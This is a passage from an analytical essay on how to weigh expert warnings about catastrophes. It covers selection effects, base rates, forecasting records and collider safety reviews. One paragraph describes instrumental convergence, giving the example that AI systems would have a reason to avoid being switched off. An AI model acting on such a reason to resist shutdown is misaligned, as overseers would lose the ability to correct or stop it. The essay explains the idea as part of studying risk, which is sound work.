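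This is better evidence than a suspicion about people's motives, because specialist knowledge can't explain the difference on this question. But some people write 0.1% when they mean "very unlikely" and others write 0.01%, and that habit alone would produce a correlation across all rare disasters. Superforecasters may also be a selected group, since any who were alarmed by the arguments had a reason to give up general forecasting and work on the hazard, which would leave calmer people behind.

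Clancy's second reason is that the participants who best predicted other people's forecasts tended to see less danger. Among superforecasters, the most accurate fifth put the risk of human extinction by 2100 at 0.4%, and the least accurate fifth put it at 7%. Among specialists, the figures were 1.1% and 32%. Clancy takes this accuracy as a sign of understanding other people's arguments. But people often assume that others think as they do, and if someone with an extreme estimate assumes this, they will predict badly however much they know about the hazard.

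His remaining reason is the track record of specialists, which he admits is scant. In one study, academics and superforecasters predicted the effects of aid programmes about equally well, though the superforecasters were better at giving ranges. In another, futurists and biosecurity experts gave probabilities for biological attacks by various groups between 2013 and 2022. Their lowest estimates added up to 1.23 attacks, their middle estimates to 2.75 and their highest to 5.4, and apparently one attack happened. If such attacks are independent, exactly one is about twice as probable under the lowest total as under the middle one, which only weakly favours the lower estimates.

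Clancy's report is a small piece of evidence that funders don't dictate what researchers conclude. He was a research fellow at Open Philanthropy, which had spent heavily on reducing these risks, but his report sided with the people who thought the risks were small.

### Filters that hide concern

Selection can also make experts look calmer than the evidence warrants. In *Risk and Scientific Reputation*, Price (2022) describes reputation traps, subjects with such a bad name that scientists avoid them. Anyone who looks into one with an open mind risks getting a bad name too. In 2012, when Price was helping to plan a Cambridge centre for the study of existential risk, he told the astronomer Martin Rees that people thought some of its topics "a bit flakey". Rees agreed and said this was why the project mattered. They hoped Cambridge's reputation would make it safer for others to study such risks.

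Price's main example is cold fusion. In 1989 the chemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons claimed to have found signs of nuclear fusion at around room temperature. Other laboratories failed to repeat their results, and most scientists then treated the subject as a disgrace. A scientist at a US Navy laboratory later recalled that working on it "was considered a career ender". Price reports that an editor proposed Price's essay on cold fusion for a collection of science writing, but a physicist vetoed it.

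Cold fusion is a better example of scientists being penalized for curiosity than of scientists wrongly rejecting a truth. By Price's own account, a US government energy agency noted in 2021 that the field still had no widely accepted, repeatable experiment and no sound theory. One inventor's reactor had once impressed Price, but the inventor's backers refused to pay after a year-long test. Price still expects the science to become mainstream. Even if he is wrong, scientists are evidently penalized for taking a disreputable idea seriously, and some feared catastrophes are disreputable ideas too.

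Fear of ridicule makes a specialist's silence weaker evidence that a hazard isn't real. In the earlier example, learning that one specialist wasn't worried lowered the probability of a real hazard from 2% to about 1%. If fear of ridicule keeps half of all worried specialists quiet, a specialist will say nothing about 70% of real hazards and 90% of unreal ones, and one specialist's silence lowers the probability only to about 1.6%.

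Ridicule can also worsen the original selection effect. People already convinced of a danger may accept the damage to their careers, while a mildly curious scientist with no strong view has little reason to. Ridicule therefore keeps out people like the five, whose opinions would be most informative to outsiders.

Even scientists who do speak may understate what they have found. Keynyn Brysse and colleagues argued in 2013 that climate scientists tend to do this because their professional norms favour restraint and make dramatic claims look suspect. Joseph Farman's long delay in publishing his ozone measurements is consistent with this.

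The largest group affected by selection is the scientists who never study the hazard. In the example, 945 of the 950 scientists with no prior concern never study it, so they stay unworried whether or not it is real. A survey of all 1,000 would find 5% worried if the hazard is unreal and 5.5% if it is real. The majority's lack of worry is therefore almost worthless as evidence of safety. Someone who dismisses the specialists' concern because worried people chose the field can't then cite the wider profession's lack of concern as reassurance, because most of its members chose not to study the hazard.

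An outsider who discards both groups' opinions is left with the prior probability of the danger. The selection argument can show that concern is weak evidence for the danger, but it gives no reason to go below that prior.

### Learning and selection in a survey of AI researchers

The same ambiguity appears in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025), a survey of 111 experts in artificial intelligence. About 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% agreed that people generally overstate such risks, so at least a fifth of the sample must have accepted both statements. An expert can think a risk deserves some concern and still think that the best-known people warning about it exaggerate.

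Field also asked how well the experts knew certain ideas from research on AI safety. One was instrumental convergence, the tendency of intelligent agents to pursue some of the same intermediate goals whatever their final goals are. A system built to design drugs and one built to trade shares would both do their jobs worse if someone switched them off, so each would have a reason to avoid that. Only 21% of the experts knew the idea well or fairly well, and 63% had either never heard of it or knew only the name. (The paper's abstract gives 21% as the share who had heard of it, which doesn't match the detailed results.)

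The least concerned experts tended to be the least familiar with ideas such as instrumental convergence. Field suggests that some scepticism about the risks comes from not knowing the research rather than disagreeing with it. But the link was weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with the view that people overstate the risks, so it accounted for about 5% of the variation in answers. It had no significant correlation with the view that researchers should be concerned.

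Selection would produce the same pattern. People who know what a "trine" is are more likely to believe in astrology, mainly because believers are more likely to read about it. Two invented histories of 100 experts show that both explanations can fit the same facts exactly. In both histories, 25 of the experts have read the safety literature.

In the first history, 30 experts are concerned from the start. Half of them read the literature, as do 10 of the 70 who are unconcerned, and nobody changes their mind. That leaves 15 concerned experts among the 25 readers and 15 among the 75 non-readers. In the second history, only 20 experts are concerned at the start, and the 25 readers are a random sample that includes five of them. Reading then persuades ten of the other 20 readers. A survey taken at the end would give the same figures for both histories, even though reading changed no minds in the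 first and tripled the number of concerned readers in the second.

About 10% of the people Field emailed replied, and he acknowledges that those already interested in safety may have been more willing to. Only ten respondents were safety researchers, and most of them came from the fellowship programme that supported the study. They disagreed much more strongly than the academics with the claim that people overstate catastrophic risks, but such a small and similar group can't show whether studying safety changed their views or people with those views chose the field.

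One part of the survey tried to separate the effect of reading warnings from the tendency of concerned people to seek them out. Field had each participant rate a set of statements, read a short passage and rate the statements again. Software assigned the passages at random, so concerned people couldn't choose the alarming ones. Three of the passages were warnings about technology, and the fourth was a news story about AI that didn't mention existential risk. Concern rose slightly after the reading, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance. With 87 people spread over four passages, the test could easily have missed a modest effect. Less than five minutes of reading is also a poor substitute for years of study.

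Better data would record people's views before they take up the subject and keep following them, including those who leave.

| What researchers could record | If study creates the concern | If concern leads people to study |
|---|---|---|
| Views just before people take up the subject | Much like their colleagues' | Already more worried than their colleagues' |
| Views after several years of study | More worried than at the start | About as worried as at the start |
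| Views of people whom an employer or a random draw assigned to the subject | Become more worried | Stay much like their colleagues' |

Both processes probably operate in most fields, and records like these would show how much each contributes. They still wouldn't show that the people who became worried were right, because a one-sided literature could also alarm newcomers about a hazard that isn't real. To test for that, researchers could choose newcomers at random and give some the usual reading, and others the same reading plus the best replies that well-paid critics could write. If concern grew even among those who read the replies, it would be hard to attribute to the selection of either people or arguments.

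## The case that most such worries are later corrected

The selection argument is about why specialists worry. An older and simpler argument is only about whether their warnings came true. The reasoning is that experts have warned of many catastrophes that didn't come, so the one they are warning of now won't come either. Overpopulation is a favourite example. In this form the argument is invalid, because a warning can be right even if earlier ones were wrong. Several similar arguments are better, though, and some of them withstand scrutiny.

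### Looking for a valid form

The argument needs a general rule that connects the old cases to the new one. "Most new technologies turn out to be safe" would work for some hazards, but it doesn't cover common examples such as population growth, which isn't a technology. "The world has never ended" has held so far, but many warnings are about mass death rather than the end of the world, and wars and epidemics have killed tens of millions of people more than once since 1900.

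A more modest version of the argument uses a failed warning only to show that experts can be wrong. This refutes anyone who is completely certain of disaster, but few people are. Expert reassurance can also be wrong, as it was in the article that told readers not to worry about chain reactions in uranium. Someone who gives a catastrophe a 10% chance has already allowed for expert error, and needn't lower the figure on hearing that experts are sometimes wrong.

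The example may remind readers of many other false alarms, which together might be good evidence even if the single case isn't. But most people can also remember dangers that the public took too lightly, such as tobacco and leaded petrol. The argument depends on false alarms outnumbering those dangers, and remembering some false alarms doesn't show that they do.

The failed warning might still count as a small piece of evidence, depending on how the speaker found it. Suppose a listener thinks it equally likely that half of expert warnings fail and that 90% do. If the speaker picked a past warning at random and it turned out to have failed, that result is 1.8 times as probable on the second view, so the listener should raise their probability for that view from 50% to 64%. If the speaker went looking for a failed warning, they would have found one on either view, so the listener should stay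 at 50%.

As with the shuttle launches, a run of safe outcomes is weak evidence when each warning claimed only a small risk. *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument* uses the example of the fear that sending Ukraine a new type of weapon might provoke Russia into using a nuclear one. It compares a theory that each new weapon carries a 2% risk of this with a theory that there is no risk. Someone who starts out thinking the two equally likely should still give the first a 48.5% probability after three new weapons arrive without a nuclear attack. By the same arithmetic, fifty new weapons without an attack would lower that probability only to about 27%.

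### Counting the failures

The best form of the induction replaces the example with a base rate, which is how often similar warnings have come true. Estimating that rate requires a reference class, a set of past cases similar to the present one. If none of the 20 warnings in a class came true, the raw frequency is zero. Treating zero as the true rate would mean that no future warning could be right, and 20 is far too few cases to show that.

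The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace found a way round this problem. His rule of succession says that after *n* cases with *s* successes, the probability of success in the next case is (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2). A "success" here is a warning that came true. The rule treats the true success rate *p* as unknown and starts by giving every value from 0 to 1 equal weight. At any given rate, the chance of 20 failures in a row is (1 − *p*)²⁰, so low rates gain weight and high ones lose it. The new average of *p* is

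∫ *p*(1 − *p*)²⁰ d*p* ÷ ∫ (1 − *p*)²⁰ d*p* = 1/462 ÷ 1/21 = 1/22

with both integrals running from 0 to 1. The next warning therefore has a chance of about 4.5%.

| Past warnings in the class | How many came true | Chance for the next one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 0 | 33% |
| 20 | 0 | 4.5% |
| 20 | 2 | 13.6% |
| 100 | 0 | 1.0% |

The rule is weakest in the first row, because few people would give a catastrophe even odds before looking at any cases. The starting assumption matters less as cases accumulate. Someone who expected only a tenth of warnings to come true, as firmly as if they had already seen eight warnings fail, would put the chance at 1 in 30, or 3.3%, after the same 20 cases.

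A figure of 4.5% is too low to support confident predictions of disaster, but it is more than double the 2% prior in the earlier examples. People who cite a long list of failed warnings usually want to dismiss the next one, but a 1 in 22 chance does not justify dismissing a warning about a catastrophe that could kill millions.

The 4.5% base rate already reflects expert concern, because experts were worried in every case in the class. Multiplying it by the likelihood ratio for a worried specialist would count the same evidence twice. Only something that sets the present warning apart, such as better tests of the mechanism than earlier experts had, can justify a different figure. The rule also assumes that the cases are alike and correctly sorted. A list that counts averted harms as false alarms will give too low a rate.

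### Why the hard cases stay frightening

Laplace's rule treats every hazard in the class alike, but Garfinkel's argument in *We should expect to worry more about speculative risks* depends on some hazards being easier to study than others. He gives only the most plausible threats to human survival an initial 10% probability of being real, and thinks something like the collapse of honeybee populations deserves less than 1% when people first hear of it. If people could see clearly whether one of the most plausible threats was real, there would be about a 90% chance that they would end up less worried. They can get much of that clarity about some hazards, but when they can't, their worry stays roughly where it began.

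Specialists who have behaved reasonably will then worry most about the hazards they understand least. Garfinkel thinks this matches what people who study threats to human survival believe. In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord ranks engineered pandemics above nuclear war and climate change, and he calls the case for risk from artificial intelligence the most speculative in the book. Climate researchers have models with some proven validity, records of how past temperature changes affected living things, and precise concepts such as sea level. When Garfinkel wrote in 2022, researchers on AI risk relied on rough analogies, ambiguous terms such as "objectives", and the behaviour of systems that would probably differ greatly from later ones. Even if the risk were tiny, he found it hard to see how they could become confident of that.

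One commenter objected that an ideal reasoner would know that poorly understood options tend to look more extreme than they are, and so wouldn't fear them more than other options. Garfinkel replied with an example about two slot machines, each with a 10% chance of always paying and a 90% chance of never paying. The gambler can't see the payout after pulling the lever but can research the machines. The first machine has a model number, so the gambler can ring the manufacturer, but the second has no markings. The gambler will most likely learn that the first machine never pays, and will still give the second a 10% chance of paying. The gambler should then prefer the second machine, although nobody has found anything in its favour. If the machines deliver catastrophes instead of money, the gambler should fear the second one more.

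The same commenter objected that with enough machines, some would be both readable and certain to pay, and a gambler who found one would forget about the unmarked machine. Likewise, if many hazards deserved an initial 10%, researchers should by now have found one that was clearly real, and it should dominate everyone's worries. Garfinkel answered that very few hazards qualify, perhaps nuclear war, AI, pandemics, nanotechnology, climate change and overpopulation. If there are six, each with an independent 10% chance of being a major threat, there is a 53% chance that none of them is. The commenter suggested another explanation: societies stop activities that prove dangerous, so the ones that still cause worry would be those whose danger remains in doubt.

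Not everyone accepts the 10%. The commenter whose first impression was about 2% raised it to 10% only because many people were still worried, so the same worry can't also be a reason to go higher. A third commenter thought that a technology more powerful than humans might deserve a starting figure of 50%, whatever else people knew about it. Garfinkel also excludes people who find the existing arguments for disaster close to decisive. They don't think the risk is hard to analyse, so they have no particular reason to expect that understanding it better would make them less worried.

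### Expecting to be corrected

A person can reasonably worry about a risk while expecting that further study will probably make them less worried, though it is natural to ask why they aren't less worried already. Lewis explains why in *Rational predictions often update predictably*, the post that partly inspired Garfinkel's. A rational forecast has to equal the average of the forecasts one expects to hold later, weighted by how likely each is, but it doesn't have to equal their median.

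For a 10% belief that complete knowledge would settle, the sum is

10% = 0.9 × 0% + 0.1 × 100%

If a 10% estimate of a risk is well calibrated, learning the truth will lower it to zero nine times in ten and raise it to 100% one time in ten. Study that leaves some uncertainty has a similar but smaller effect. If it lowers the estimate to 2% in nine cases out of ten, it must raise it to 82% in the tenth to keep the average at 10%. The correction is usually downwards, but the rare upward correction is much larger. Carlsmith likewise calls it a misconception that people should never be able to predict which way their beliefs will move.

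Small steps follow the same rule. Lewis imagines a forecaster who gives the French president Emmanuel Macron a 60% chance of re-election. The next piece of news will probably favour Macron and raise the figure to 63%, but it may instead lower it to 54%. The expected change is zero if good news is twice as likely as bad. Over several months, the forecast could climb steadily even if the forecaster made no mistakes.

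An expert's estimate of a risk can fall steadily even if it was reasonable at the start. For example, a chemist might think there is a 10% chance that one of ten drums in a store is explosive, with each drum equally likely to be the one, and test them in turn. After one harmless result the chance that an explosive drum remains is 9.1%, after two it is 8.2%, after five it is 5.3%, and after nine it is 1.1%. The initial 10% was right given what the chemist knew, and in one such store out of ten a test would have raised the estimate to 100%. Someone who saw only the falling figures might wrongly conclude that the chemist had been too worried at the start and too slow to admit it.

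People who were wrong can use this defence too. Bronfman observes in *Rationality in Hindsight* that people whose predictions fail may still insist that they judged the evidence correctly at the time. A single case can't settle whether they did. Lewis recommends checking forecasters' calibration, that is, whether the things they call 80% likely happen about 80% of the time. Among hazards that deserve a 10% estimate, about one in ten should turn out to be real. The chance that 20 independent hazards would all prove unreal is 12% if the right estimate for each is 10%, and 67% if it is 2%. Twenty corrections without an exception would therefore favour 2% over 10% by a ratio of about 5.5. The later-correction argument needs a count of this kind to show that experts worry too much, because most worries about such hazards would be corrected even if experts had judged the risks well.

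The same arithmetic makes people who dismiss every worry look like better forecasters than they are. Lewis describes ten events that a well-calibrated crowd puts at 90% each and a bolder forecaster puts at 99%. Nine of the ten happen, so the bold forecaster looks wiser than the crowd nine times. But the bold forecaster's Brier score, which penalises forecasts by the square of their error, is 0.196, worse than the crowd's 0.180. The same scores apply if a sceptic gives ten hazards a 1% chance each, others give them 10%, and one hazard turns out to be real. The sceptic was closer to the truth on the other nine but is still the worse forecaster.

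The rule also limits how low a sceptic's estimate can be. A comment on *AI Doom and David Hume* points out that nobody can consistently put a risk below 0.5% while believing there is more than a 10% chance of later having good reason to put it above 5%. That possibility alone contributes more than 0.1 × 0.05, or 0.5%, to today's figure. Likewise, if worried people expect study to lower their estimate and can't describe any finding that would sharply raise it, their present estimate is too high.

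### What lasting concern is worth

Lasting expert concern is stronger evidence of a real risk where scrutiny could have exposed a false worry. Suppose specialists in two hypothetical fields are still worried about 90% of real hazards after years of study. In the first field, scrutiny works well and they are still worried about only 10% of unreal hazards. Lasting concern is therefore 9 times as likely for a real hazard as for an unreal one, and it raises a prior probability of 2% to about 15.5%. In the second field, they are still worried about 70% of unreal hazards, so lasting concern is only about 1.3 times as likely for a real hazard and raises the same prior to about 2.6%.

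Specialists in the first field will usually stop worrying. Starting from a 2% probability that the hazard is real, there is an 88% chance that scrutiny removes their concern, which lowers the probability to about 0.2%. Under the rule on future beliefs, this likely fall must be balanced by a less likely rise, to 15.5% if the concern survives. In the second field the concern survives about 70% of the time, so its survival is only weak evidence that the hazard is real.

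These ratios also show how worry becomes concentrated on hazards that are hard to analyse. The table starts with 100 plausible hazards, half easy to analyse and half hard, with 10% of each half assumed to be real.

| | Easy to analyse | Hard to analyse |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards at the start | 50 | 50 |
| Real hazards among them | 5 | 5 |
| Hazards that still worry specialists after study | 9 | 36 |
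| Share of those that are real | 50% | 12.5% |
| Hazards that no longer worry them | 41 | 14 |
| Share of those that are real | 1.2% | 3.6% |

Four fifths of the lasting worries, 36 in all, concern hazards that are hard to analyse, although such hazards are real no more often than the others. An outsider who hears that specialists have worried about something for decades is probably hearing about one of these 36, and should put the chance that the hazard is real nearer 12.5% than 50%. This supports the sceptics, since seven in eight of these worries are groundless. But 12.5% is still above the starting figure of 10%, so the failure of study to settle the question is no reason to go below that figure.

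An outsider can get some idea of which column of the table a hazard belongs in by asking what the specialists have stopped worrying about. Atmospheric chemists lowered their estimates of ozone loss several times before the Antarctic measurements arrived, so their methods could evidently reduce their concern. If a field has never dropped or reduced a concern, its methods may be unable to do so, or all its concerns may have been sound. The people who stopped worrying may also have left the field, in which case the concern that remains is even weaker evidence than the table suggests.

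Corrections can also be wrong. According to a passage quoted under the first version of Garfinkel's argument, when an analysis gives a catastrophe a tiny probability, the chance of a hidden flaw in the analysis may be much larger. Suppose a calculation puts the risk at 1 in a million, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the calculation is badly flawed, in which case the risk is 1 in 100. The overall risk is then about 11 in a million, and almost all of it comes from the possible flaw. A reassuring analysis can therefore reduce a worry only as far as the analysis can be trusted.

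### One forecaster's record

Failures can also be counted by person instead of by type of hazard. Eliezer Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom did more than anyone else to develop and spread the fear that an AI system with the wrong goals could kill everyone. By 2022 Yudkowsky was writing as though this was virtually certain. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, Garfinkel (2022) argued that readers shouldn't defer to Yudkowsky more than to any other intelligent person who had spent a long time on the question.

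Garfinkel cited two of Yudkowsky's early predictions as clearly wrong. In 1999, when Yudkowsky was about 20, he guessed that nanotechnology capable of destroying the planet would arrive by 2010, and he thought someone would almost certainly misuse it deliberately. In 2001, he expected his own small team to build an AI that would surpass human beings between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010.

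The other examples are more open to dispute. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky described a small group in a basement whose program, without much computing power, would suddenly rewrite itself and transform the world. Garfinkel thinks this scenario looks less plausible because huge amounts of computing power and data have since proved important. In the early 2010s, Yudkowsky put the chance of AI catastrophe at around 50%. Garfinkel thinks this was much higher than the arguments of the time could support, because they relied on a very sudden leap in AI's abilities that many researchers came to doubt.

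Garfinkel called his examples cherry-picked and said that a fuller survey would surely look better for Yudkowsky. He defended the choice by saying that Yudkowsky was already widely respected and often drew attention to his own successes. As with failed warnings, a search for misses will find some in almost anyone's record, so they should be judged against the total number of predictions. Two clear misses would be damning out of four predictions but excellent out of forty. Garfinkel later wrote that he should have explained that he chose the first examples that came to mind.

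In the longest reply in the comments, one reader compared the nanotechnology prediction to a bad school essay. The reader argued that Yudkowsky was barely an adult at the time, had long since disowned his views from before 2002, and had labelled the 2001 date "only a guess". The reader also thought several of the disputed predictions were right. Garfinkel didn't accept the comparison. He argued that few people of that age conclude that a new technology will soon kill everyone and then spend years trying to prevent it, and that the old prediction closely resembles the current one.

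Another objection was that Garfinkel had measured the wrong thing. The critic argued that people who break new ground make large claims, some of which fail, and that many cautious people have no embarrassing predictions because they have never made an important one. Garfinkel agreed that Yudkowsky was unusually innovative but said this didn't settle whether his probabilities deserved unusual weight. The first person to take seriously the idea that covid leaked from a laboratory isn't necessarily the best judge today of whether it did. Pioneers have had longer to think, and on the whole Garfinkel would defer to them somewhat more than to others. But they may be attached to their theories, and some may have been early because they were overconfident.

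The critic proposed correcting for overconfidence, for instance by reading Yudkowsky's 90% as 45%, while still giving his general outlook a lot of weight, and added that a factor of two seldom changes a funding decision. Another commenter replied that the gap could be far larger. If AI is 99.99% certain to kill everyone, preventing extinction by a pandemic helps in only 1 case in 10,000. If the figure is 50%, that work keeps half its value. An original thinker with poor calibration can still teach someone a lot about which dangers to study, but dividing money between dangers requires roughly correct probabilities.

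A person's poor record is a reason to give less weight to their concern, but not to other people's, unless those people took their views from that person. Garfinkel himself noted that many other experts were very concerned about AI. He estimated a low-to-mid single-digit percentage chance that it would cause an existential catastrophe this century, and described even that as extremely high.

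## The case for acting on concern even if it is weak evidence

Garfinkel called a few per cent an extremely high chance of an AI catastrophe, but few people would say the same of a 4% chance of rain, because much less would be lost. Some writers conclude from this that outsiders can often decide what to do about a risk before they decide how much to trust the experts who worry about it. If wrongly dismissing a warning could lead to millions of deaths and wrongly acting on it would cause a short delay, weak evidence may be enough to justify the delay.

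Price's slogan for this view is "big bang, low bar". He draws on the philosopher Heather Douglas, who points out that how much evidence people demand depends on which mistake would be worse. Emergency rooms treat many healthy patients as possible heart attack victims to avoid missing a real one. Criminal courts let some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. With a possible catastrophe, Price thinks the burden of proof should fall on those who want to dismiss it. They need to be almost certain, while those who raise the concern need only show that it deserves attention. A low bar for raising concerns also partly offsets the pressure on scientists to avoid disreputable subjects.

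Price was responding to a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday and called such talk fearmongering. He takes no side on whether AI will cause a catastrophe, but argues that the editors couldn't have had the expertise to be as sure as their dismissal required. He suggests the record of commercial aviation, roughly one serious accident in 10 million flights, as a crude upper limit on acceptable risk. Even this limit is fairly lax for a threat to everyone, because a 1 in 10 million chance of killing 8 billion people amounts to 800 deaths on average.

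### When a precaution is worth its cost

Price's slogan leaves open how low the bar should be. A standard rule from decision theory gives an answer. Let *p* be the probability of a loss, *L* its size and *C* the cost of a precaution that would remove the risk. The precaution is worth taking if

*C* < *p* × *L*

A precaution that removes a risk entirely is worth taking if the probability of the loss, *p*, exceeds *C*/*L*, where *C* is the cost of the precaution and *L* is the size of the loss. This threshold falls as the possible loss grows or the precaution gets cheaper. The probability of the loss is lower than the probability that the hazard is real. A precaution that removes only half the risk is worth half as much.

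Suppose a new industrial chemical has a 1% chance of causing $10 billion of damage, an expected loss of $100 million. A ban would cost $500 million, so it isn't worthwhile, but a $2 million study might be. Suppose the study would flag 80% of harmful chemicals and about 5% of harmless ones. Out of 1,000 chemicals like this one, 10 are harmful, and the studies would flag 8 of those along with about 50 harmless ones. A flagged chemical therefore has about a 14% chance of being harmful and an expected loss of about $1.4 billion, which is enough to justify a ban.

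| Policy for 1,000 such chemicals | Cost of studies and bans | Damage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | $0 | $100 billion | $100 billion |
| Ban them all | $500 billion | $0 | $500 billion |
| Study each one and ban those flagged | $31 billion | $20 billion | $51 billion |

The study pays for itself because its result can change the decision. If it also flagged 40% of harmless chemicals, a flag would raise the probability of harm only from 1% to 2%. That is below the 5% needed to justify a ban, so the $2 million would be wasted. When a hazard is hard to test, there may be no safe study whose result could change the decision. "At least fund more research" is good advice only when somebody can say what the research might find and what people would then do differently.

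The size of the loss also determines how much disagreements about experts matter. If the chemical could cause $200 billion of damage, a ban would be worthwhile at any probability of harm above 0.25%. Someone who trusts the worried experts and puts the probability at 75% should support the ban, and so should a sceptic who puts it at 0.3%. With only $10 billion at stake, the sceptic should oppose the ban, so the decision would depend on how far to trust the experts.

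### What a reassurance is worth

When a catastrophe would be vast, only a tiny probability can justify ignoring it, and experts sometimes claim to have shown that the probability is tiny. Such a claim is only as trustworthy as the analysis behind it, and Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, express this as a formula. Let X be the catastrophe, and let A mean that the experts' safety argument is sound. Their report gives P(X|A), the probability of catastrophe if the argument is sound. People deciding what to do need P(X), which also covers the possibility that the argument is flawed:

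P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Its argument looks solid, with only a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw, but if it is flawed, the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 1,000. The chance that the argument is flawed and the catastrophe happens is then one in a million, so the overall risk is about a thousand times the reported figure. If the reported figure were one in a trillion, the overall risk would still be about one in a million.

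A failure rate of 1 in 1,000 is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all journals received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Hospital staff give the wrong dose for about 1–2% of the drugs they administer, although lives depend on it. Experts can also calculate correctly from a bad model. In 1954, American physicists expected the Castle Bravo nuclear test to yield 4 to 8 megatons, but the result was 15 because they had overlooked a reaction involving one form of lithium. The fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. These examples don't measure how often safety reports fail, but they make a failure rate of one in a billion very hard to believe.

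Extra uncertainty might lower a moderate risk estimate as easily as raise it, but an estimate of one in a billion has almost no room to fall. Ord and colleagues admit that their own argument could be wrong. Even if there is a 90% chance that people should accept the report's figure as it stands, the remaining 10% would raise the overall risk to about one in 10 million.

The weak point is P(X|not A), the probability of disaster if the safety argument is flawed, which "Probing the Improbable" concedes is the hardest term to estimate. A flaw in the argument creates no new danger and only returns people to whatever probability was reasonable before they heard it. If that probability was 1 in 1,000, the flaw matters a great deal. If it was 1 in 10 million, the overall risk in the example would be about 1.1 in a billion, hardly more than the report claimed. Outsiders can use the formula to identify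 which question to ask, but they still need to judge how plausible the feared mechanism was in the first place.

### Colliders and the end of the Earth

In 1999, Brookhaven National Laboratory was about to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together. When people asked whether it might create a black hole, the physicist Frank Wilczek replied that this wasn't credible. According to *The Black Hole Case* (2009), he then added, apparently as an afterthought, that it might possibly produce strangelets. These are hypothetical lumps of matter containing many "strange" quarks, which ordinary nuclei lack. A stable, negatively charged strangelet could attract nuclei and convert them, growing until it had consumed the Earth. Wilczek called such a disaster "not plausible", but his attempt at reassurance seems to have started the controversy.

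Brookhaven asked Wilczek, Jaffe, Busza and a fourth physicist to review the danger. Their *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* found that strange matter would be a danger only if four conditions all held, and that theory counted against each of them. Strange matter would have to be stable in bulk, small lumps of it would have to last long enough to do harm, the lumps would have to be negatively charged, and the collider would have to be able to make them.

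The reviewers also offered evidence that didn't depend on this theory. Cosmic rays have struck the Moon for billions of years, causing about 10²⁸ collisions between iron nuclei at energies matching those of an older, weaker accelerator. None of these collisions turned the Moon into strange matter. RHIC would produce only about 2 × 10¹¹ collisions in ten years, but it would collide gold nuclei instead of iron, at much higher energies, so the reviewers had to make assumptions about how strangelets form and survive. Depending on those assumptions, their final upper limits on the chance of disaster ranged from 2 in 100 billion to 1 in 100,000.

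*Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, by a second group (Dar, De Rujula and Heinz, 1999), used supernovae to estimate the risk. If cosmic rays colliding in space made dangerous strangelets, some would end up in stars and destroy them in blasts resembling supernovae. From the number of supernovae observed, the group calculated that RHIC had less than a 2 in 100 million chance of destroying the Earth over ten years, and concluded that it was safe "beyond reasonable doubt".

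The physicist Adrian Kent thought these limits were far too weak to be reassuring. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003), he multiplied them by the world's population, then about 6 billion. The supernova limit allowed up to 120 expected deaths, and the reviewers' most cautious limit up to 60,000. He doubted that any government would approve an experiment that was certain to kill 120 members of the public. The leader of a panel at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, called this multiplication "absurd", but the cost rule requires the same calculation.

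The first version of the Brookhaven review said that an upper limit of about 1 in 10,000 on the chance of disaster left "a comfortable margin of error". The supernova group claimed that its figure of 2 in 100 million per ten-year run made RHIC safe to run for 500 million years. At that rate, the expected number of disasters over those 50 million runs is one. After Kent criticised the Brookhaven reviewers' reassuring phrases, the reviewers dropped them and said they weren't trying to decide what risk was acceptable. RHIC started in 2000. Johnson (2016), in *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk*, contrasts this with how American regulators treat private companies, where they often act on a one in a million chance of killing a single person.

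Kent's figures are upper limits, and he stresses that the true risk may well have been zero. The reviewers replied that the theoretical arguments were enough without the evidence from the Moon. They also noted that the loopholes in that evidence didn't make dangerous strangelets any more likely, which in effect means that P(X|not A) was tiny. A better defence would have combined the two kinds of argument. If theory had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, and the evidence from the Moon limited the risk in that case to 1 in 100,000, the overall limit would be 1 in 100 million. This would still allow up to 60 expected deaths. Kent also warned that the two arguments weren't independent, since inferring anything from the Moon's survival requires some of the same theory.

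Another flaw emerged in 2005, when RHIC had been running for five years on the original assessment. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, pointed out that the Earth's survival is misleading evidence because of a selection effect: nobody would be around to notice if it had been destroyed. Their new calculation, based on when planets formed, put the risk from colliders below one in a trillion per year. *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* disputes this calculation too, on the grounds that one generally can't infer the rate of such catastrophes from when the Earth formed.

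### Why the later arguments were better

The Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN, which started in 2008, revived the fear of black holes. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (Johnson, 2017) describes how the case for its safety kept changing. In 1999 physicists said no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. In 2001 theorists showed that the LHC might make them if space had extra dimensions. In 2003 a CERN report replied that such black holes would evaporate at once through Hawking radiation, a process that theory predicts but nobody has observed. In 2004 a pioneer of that theory questioned it.

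CERN then commissioned a more thorough analysis. Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008), in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, still expected black holes to evaporate, but they added arguments that would hold if this were wrong. They noted that cosmic rays had already produced the equivalent of about 100,000 LHC programmes on Earth. One difficulty is that a black hole made by a cosmic ray would be moving fast and might pass straight through the planet, while one made in a collider could be slow enough to stay. The review dealt with this in stages:

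- If black holes didn't evaporate, most would carry an electric charge. The Earth and the Sun would have stopped billions of them, with no visible harm.
- If they were somehow neutral, they would grow too slowly to endanger the Earth for billions of years, provided that space-time had at least seven dimensions.
- If there were only five or six dimensions, they could grow faster. But white dwarfs and neutron stars are dense enough to stop even neutral black holes made by cosmic rays, so astronomers would see the effects on those stars.

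The last stage also avoids the selection effect that Tegmark and Bostrom described, because people would still be here to notice if distant stars had been destroyed.

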